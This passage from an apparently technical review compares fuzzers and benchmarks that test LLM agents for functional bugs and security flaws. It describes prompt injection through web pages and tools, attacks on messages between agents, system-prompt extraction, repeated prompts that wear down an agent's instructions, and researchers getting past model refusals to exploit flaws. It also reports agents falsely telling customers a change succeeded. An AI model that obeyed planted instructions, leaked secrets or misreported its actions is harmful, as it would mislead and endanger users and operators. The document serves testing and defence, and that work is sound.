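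The value of coverage guidance is less clear, because every experiment ran with it on. Most tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage within a minute, and one minute per tool was enough to find 231 of the 253 bugs. Starting without prepared inputs reduced the number of candidates by 43%. As with AgentFuzz, good starting inputs seem to matter a great deal, and the search that follows may add less.

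Results also vary between runs, even when no language model is involved. Three full runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three, so a tool that passes one short campaign may fail the next.

### Why these verdicts are firmer

Security fuzzers that look for dangerous operations have an advantage over FLARE in judging a run. FLARE's judges must decide whether an agent's work matches a written specification, and two careful readers could disagree about that. AgentFuzz checks whether a test value from the attacker's request reached a dangerous operation, which is a yes-or-no test that a program can run when the operation executes.

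The results support this distinction. Liu and colleagues confirmed all 34 of AgentFuzz's reports, while LLMSmith, which doesn't observe the operation, was wrong in 97% of cases. ToFu detected the dangerous operation or found the hostile text in the output for 326 of its 508 candidates. For the other 182, it inferred the violation because the tool had accepted a bad argument. Manual review rejected a fifth of all candidates, but Ananto and colleagues don't report how many of these false alarms came from each group.

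Even observing a behaviour directly isn't enough to determine whether it is a flaw, because some tools are meant to run code. Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with VIPER-MCP, which finds suspicious data flows and then uses an agent to test them. VIPER-MCP reported an exploit when a tool for running scripts ran one that read a system file. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts was the tool's documented purpose.

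A security fuzzer therefore still needs a small specification, such as a list of dangerous operations and the tools that may perform them. When Ananto and colleagues applied all 74 checks to every tool, more than 90% of the reports on tools that ToFu had not previously flagged were false. But a rule such as "this tool must stay inside its folder" is much easier to write and test than a full description of what an agent should do.

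Turning a harmless test value into a real attack takes further work. Liu and colleagues replaced AgentFuzz's test values with malicious ones and exploited all 34 vulnerabilities. In 14 cases, they first had to get around the model's refusal or its instructions, and in 5 they had to escape restrictions on the code. Such a refusal isn't enough protection on its own, since a new model or different wording could remove it.

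Reliability testers could use the same kind of check for some functional failures. In ShortsMaker, a few lines of code could detect any tool call made after the director's video is finished, which would expose the loop without relying on a model's judgement. Testers would still need a judgement of the script's quality.

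## Comparing what the results measure

FLARE reported 56 functional failures, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of its attack goals with GPT-4.1, and AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities. These numbers don't rank the three tools, because each counts something different:

| Quantity | Unit counted | Denominator | Who decides | What a zero would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct functional failures (FLARE) | A breach of the extracted specification | None | Two language-model agents that read a condensed log | The two agents recognised no breach in this campaign |
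| Behaviour coverage (FLARE) | A listed behaviour or legal speaking order that occurred at least once | Everything on the list that a language model wrote from the source code | A language model that matches logs with the list | No run matched the list, so the tests or the list may be at fault |
| Injection task success rate (VeriGrey) | An attacker's goal achieved at least once | All goals in the campaign | A hand-written check for each goal | These prompts achieved nothing against this model in the runs allowed |
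| Confirmed vulnerabilities (AgentFuzz) | A flaw that lets a user's text reach a dangerous operation | None, though 828 candidate places give the scale | A program that looks for a test value, then a person | No test value reached a listed operation in the time allowed |

Coverage describes the tests, while the other three quantities describe the system under test, so zero coverage doesn't mean the application is bad. All three fuzzers that Hui and colleagues compared with FLARE executed every statement and took every branch of the chess simulation, yet scored zero on inter-agent coverage. Either the agents spoke in an order that wasn't on the list, or the matching step failed to recognise an order that was.

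The number of flaws found grows with the number of applications tested and the time spent on them, so readers also need a measure of effort. Wu and colleagues report that ChainFuzzer found 3.02 vulnerabilities per million tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use. At that rate, 365 reports come to about 121 million tokens. This figure would help a tester choose between two fuzzers that look for the same flaws and confirm them in the same way, but not between ChainFuzzer and FLARE, because a tool that runs a stranger's commands is a very different problem from a video-making application that never stops.

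The types of verdict also differ. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), four of five benchmarks for prompt injection rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no checks, such as looking for specific text or a function call. These checks are repeatable but coarse. If the attacker wants ShortsMaker to advertise a product, a check for the product's name would also count a video warning viewers against the product as a successful attack. A language model could tell the warning from an advertisement, but might not give the same verdict every time.

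### Success at least once and success per run

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 runs is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A campaign could therefore report an 87% success rate for an attack that fails 98% of the time. The rate would be 20% with 11 runs, roughly what VeriGrey allowed for each goal, and 10% with five, the number of prompts that AgentVigil carried over to new scenarios.

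Converting a cumulative rate back into a rate per run is unreliable, because goals differ in difficulty. If half the goals have a 4% chance per run and the other half are impossible, the average is 2% per run. After 100 runs, the attacker will have achieved about 49% of the goals, compared with 87% if every goal had a 2% chance. The conversion also assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't in a fuzzing campaign.

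Which rate is relevant depends on who will use it. The cumulative rate matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed and needs only one success, and to a developer who wants to know whether a fault exists at all. A customer who makes one video cares about the rate per run. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page falls between these cases, because each agent that reads the page is another chance for the attack to succeed.

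*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows how easily the two rates can be confused. The researchers tested a root agent that coordinates sub-agents. A prompt sent once revealed sensitive information in none of five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times per trial worked in three of five. The researchers conclude that repetition can overcome an agent's instructions.

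Repetition might weaken the agent's resistance, but the results could also come from having more chances to get lucky. An attack with a constant 6% chance per attempt would succeed about 60% of the time over 15 attempts, and would fail five single attempts in a row about 73% of the time. Five trials are too few to tell which explanation is right, since even an attack with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about one time in 20.

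### A thought experiment with ShortsMaker

Suppose a tester applies FLARE and AgentVigil to ShortsMaker, with two features added for illustration in earlier sections. The script writer can read web pages, and a tool calculates the video's length by running an expression as code. Everything in this table is hypothetical except FLARE's discovery of the termination bug:

| Flaw | FLARE | AgentVigil |
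|---|---|---|
| The director can't end the run | Finds it | Misses it, unless an attacker's goal concerns the end of the run |
| A fetched page tells the script writer to advertise a product | Misses it, unless a test happens to fetch such a page | Finds it if one of its prompts works |
| The director's prompt forgets the voice recording | Misses it, because the specification repeats the omission | Misses it, because no attack is involved |
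| The length tool runs any code it receives | Probably misses it | Finds it only if the tester makes running code a goal |
| The video service accepts requests without a password | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone forges a message from the script writer to the voice actor | Misses it | Misses it, because it plants text only in outside material |

FLARE could record the effects of the malicious page without identifying them as an attack. If a test fetched the page by chance, the judges might report that the script does not match the user's description. Inter-agent coverage would look normal because the agents would still take turns in an allowed order.

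The termination bug could also distort AgentVigil's results. If its check waits for the run to end, an attack might time out and count as a failure even though the finished video advertises the product. If the attacker's goal is instead to waste the owner's money by producing endless videos, every prompt would appear to succeed, because the bug already causes this without an attack. The tester should therefore run each goal's check on a few runs without an attack.

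Other tools would cover some of the remaining rows. AgentFuzz and ToFu both look for flaws like the one in the length tool.

Detecting the missing password requires a different kind of test. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the risks to an agent into four layers: infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and the model. They recommend checking for known infrastructure weaknesses with fixed rules that identify which software is running and whether it is exposed. They test agent behaviour through conversation, because some weaknesses appear only at runtime. A developer who used only FLARE and AgentVigil would not check the infrastructure.

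The silent video would probably go unnoticed until a developer read the specification closely or a viewer complained.

### From one agent to several

Of these gaps, the forged message matters most for multi-agent systems, because it can occur only when agents talk to each other. Most of the security results come from simpler systems. AgentVigil and VeriGrey get their main results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests one agent with tools. ChainFuzzer follows data through several tools, but a single agent can call them all.

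*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two attacks on communication between agents. In message injection, the attacker tampers with messages between agents, while in impersonation, one agent poses as another. Both are possible because agents often judge who is speaking from the conversation and the role descriptions, and their messages typically lack cryptographic proof of origin.

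*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which a hostile agent intercepts and changes messages. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most arrangements of agents, up to 98.5% of the time when the agents worked in a chain, and every time against MetaGPT. The higher percentages don't show that multi-agent systems are easier to attack from outside, because this attacker already controls the agents' communication, while AgentVigil's attacker controls only a web page or an email.

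An outside attacker may not need to tamper with the messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a compliance agent that incorporates an injected instruction into its reasoning and approves something it should have refused. The coordinating agent then passes the approval on without checking it. Verifying the sender wouldn't stop this attack, because the approval really does come from the compliance agent.

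Additional agents can also make an attack harder. In the group-chat experiment in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, attempts to extract a secret mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret in the conversation, but the other two didn't repeat it. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the tester can see, because a black-box tester who reads only the final answer might miss a leak that is visible in the full log.

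An attack's success rate against a single agent can therefore be higher or lower than its rate against a multi-agent system. Suppose ShortsMaker's script writer obeys a planted instruction in 70% of runs, and the voice actor carries it into the recording in 80% of those. The attack then succeeds in 56% of runs. But if three agents each read a poisoned page and each has an independent 30% chance of obeying, at least one obeys in 66% of runs. These numbers are invented, and a real test would have to measure both effects. Findings about flaws inside a tool transfer better, because a tool that runs any code it receives is dangerous whichever agent calls it.

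Several projects have started to test multi-agent systems directly. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ReMAS, a tool that trains an attacker by rewarding it for extracting system prompts, the developers' hidden instructions to the agents. A coordinator chooses which agent receives a query and may rewrite the query first, so the attack has to work even after rewriting. This is close to black-box fuzzing, but extracting a prompt is a narrow goal, and success at it doesn't show whether the attacker could make the agents send money or delete files.

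*ACIArena* (2026) is a benchmark for cascading injection, in which an attack spreads from agent to agent. Many earlier attacks were written for one system or one agent's role, or required detailed knowledge of the system's internals. ACIArena gives attacks, defences and systems a common interface so that researchers can compare them. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) called for such evaluation suites after finding that a planning agent and an executing agent were vulnerable to injection at different stages of a banking task.

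None of this work provides a security counterpart to FLARE that alters the messages between agents and uses coverage to guide the search. Ananto and colleagues outline such a fuzzer as future work. It would follow the graph of which agent messages which, mutate both messages and tool calls, and apply ToFu's existing checks each time an agent uses a tool. It would also need to track state across many steps. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) also leaves scenarios with several browser agents to future research.

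FLARE already lists the agents and the orders in which they may speak, which is part of what this would require. A tester could choose a handover from those orders, change the message, and record the tool calls that follow. The difficult part would be deciding which altered messages a real attacker could send.

### How many runs does a verdict need?

Reliability and security testers both have to judge a system that behaves differently each time. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The tester sets a required success rate and calculates a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed runs. If the interval includes rates both above and below the requirement, the verdict is inconclusive.

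Suppose ShortsMaker has to finish correctly in at least 80% of runs. If it succeeds in 9 out of 10, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds at the same rate over more runs, 90 out of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so ShortsMaker passes.

Bhardwaj estimates that a tester needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-point fall in the success rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. A standard formula for comparing new runs with a known old rate gives:

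*n* = (1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the old success rate and *p*₁ is the new one. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives about 101 runs. For a fall from 50% to 40%, it gives about 210, because results vary more when success and failure are equally likely. If the tester also has to estimate the old rate, they need more runs.

The cost of testing depends heavily on the application. Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At that price, those 5,000 runs would cost about $150.

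Testers can use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Bhardwaj reports that this reduced the number of trials by 78%. A fuzzer can save even more runs by repeating only the inputs that caused a reported failure, instead of running every mutated input 100 times. The repeated runs would show the developer whether a failure affects one user in two or one in 200.

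### When the oracle is wrong

Repeated trials reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a faulty oracle. When using τ-bench, Chen found a scoring error that had inflated each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points, and more runs would only have repeated it.

Chen proposes three tests with known answers and five checks on the state of the test environment. The checks require, for example, that scoring a run does not change the state the oracle is grading, and that the verdict does not depend on the order in which runs are scored.

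The rule about order applies to security fuzzing. Suppose a test checks for a stolen document in the attacker's mailbox, and the tester forgets to empty the mailbox between runs. After the first success, every later attack appears to succeed. The fuzzer would then favour useless prompts, so the error would affect the search as well as the final success rate.

To test all eight checks, Chen put seven kinds of defect into oracles. The checks detected 54 of the 57 variants that they could in principle distinguish, and raised no false alarms on the repaired oracle. However, the method didn't work on a second, independently built benchmark. It is also better suited to an oracle that compares databases than to one that reads text. FLARE's judges don't have a database to restore, though a tester could still check whether they give the same verdict twice on the same log.

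Chen also cites an audit by Gao and Zhou (2026) that labels each run's evidence as pass, fail or unknown. Instead of a single success rate, they report a range:

confirmed passes ÷ all runs, up to (confirmed passes + unknown) ÷ all runs

Hui and colleagues could report FLARE's failures in a similar way. As an invented example, if independent reviewers confirmed 40 of the 56 reports, rejected 6 and couldn't decide about 10, the result would be a range of 40 to 50 failures, which would be more informative than an unqualified 56.

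### When a fault is a fair test

Some testers inject faults, such as a false reply from a tool, and observe whether the agent recovers. FLARE doesn't inject faults, so it could report unrecovered tool errors only when such errors happened to occur during its tests. Huo and colleagues mention MAS-FIRE, which classifies faults for multi-agent systems, but find no single scheme that covers tools, memory and communication between agents.

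Such a test can be hard to interpret because different failures can end in the same error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a flight reservation. The tester blocks the change but lets the tool report success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. Only the second agent ignored evidence that the change had failed.

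He et al. injected four kinds of fault into 1,191 runs with five agent configurations. In 44 of the runs, the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would more than double the true number.

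Failing to check is still a fault, and the customer has the wrong flight either way. But the developer would fix it differently, by requiring the agent to confirm each change before reporting it.

Prompt injection raises the same problem in reverse, because an attack may fail only because the agent never opened the page with the planted text. A tester who records tool calls could exclude the runs where this happened. If an attack succeeds in 10 out of 100 runs but the agent opened the page in only 20, the success rate is 10% overall and 50% among the runs that tested the agent's resistance.

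### Unsafe cases that benchmarks miss

A fixed benchmark can't show what it leaves out, so Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built SafeAudit to measure the gaps in agent-safety benchmarks. SafeAudit doesn't assume a malicious user. In one case, a user asks an agent to deal with an invoice in a specific email, and the agent replies to that email but takes the payment link from a different, possibly malicious one.

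SafeAudit works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each unsafe case in an existing benchmark into a rule that would prevent it. The researchers reduce these to a small set.
2. A language model lists realistic series of tool calls that could go wrong, then writes user requests that lead to them. The main experiment used 25 patterns with 20 requests each.
3. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, it reruns the requests that still lead to unsafe behaviour and drops those that have become safe.
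4. It divides the number of cases that remain unsafe by the number of all generated cases. This is the uncovered rate.

The averages below, calculated from the published results, each combine four environments, such as email or travel:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

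Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. The average over all 36 results is 31%, but every result for AgentHarm is below 20%. The rate is a share of the requests that SafeAudit generated, although the wording suggests a share of all unsafe patterns, whose number is unknown.

A more serious problem is that the uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as on gaps in the benchmark. A case can remain unsafe because the benchmark never led to a suitable rule, or because the agent had one and didn't follow it. With the same benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the average uncovered rate is 60% when GPT-4o-mini runs the agent and 20% when Llama does.

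SafeAudit's reruns lower its rate, because a case counts as uncovered only if the agent behaves unsafely every time. If an agent behaves unsafely in 80% of runs whatever its instructions, a case has only an 11% chance of still counting as uncovered after 10 reruns (0.8¹⁰). VeriGrey counts a goal if the attack works once, so the same unpredictable agent would produce a high rate in VeriGrey and a low one in SafeAudit.

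The verdicts come from a language model with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking. Benchmarks miss unsafe cases under either judge, but the exact percentages depend on which judge is used.

### Results on newer models

Chen and colleagues also ran SafeAudit on five stronger models, in five environments from Agent-SafetyBench:

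| Model | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.8% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% | 46.4% |

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o-mini, whose rates in the same environments ranged from 37.8% to 69.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training and to GPT-5 being better at applying the rules to new cases. But SafeAudit doesn't adapt its requests to the agent's earlier responses, so a search aimed at GPT-5 might find more, as AgentVigil's new search did against a defended agent.

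Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in the fuzzing studies. FLARE's main results come from GPT-4.1, and AgentVigil's come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey against newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, in their small OpenClaw experiment. Bhardwaj's trials used models of about the same age, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ananto and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to review tool code, not as an agent under attack.

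Some results will go out of date sooner than others. A new model can change how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction or departs from its prompt, so testers should measure those rates again whenever the model changes. But a tool that opens files outside its folder will keep doing so until someone fixes the code. Likewise, the communication setting in ShortsMaker would still prevent the director from speaking twice in a row, even with a more capable model.
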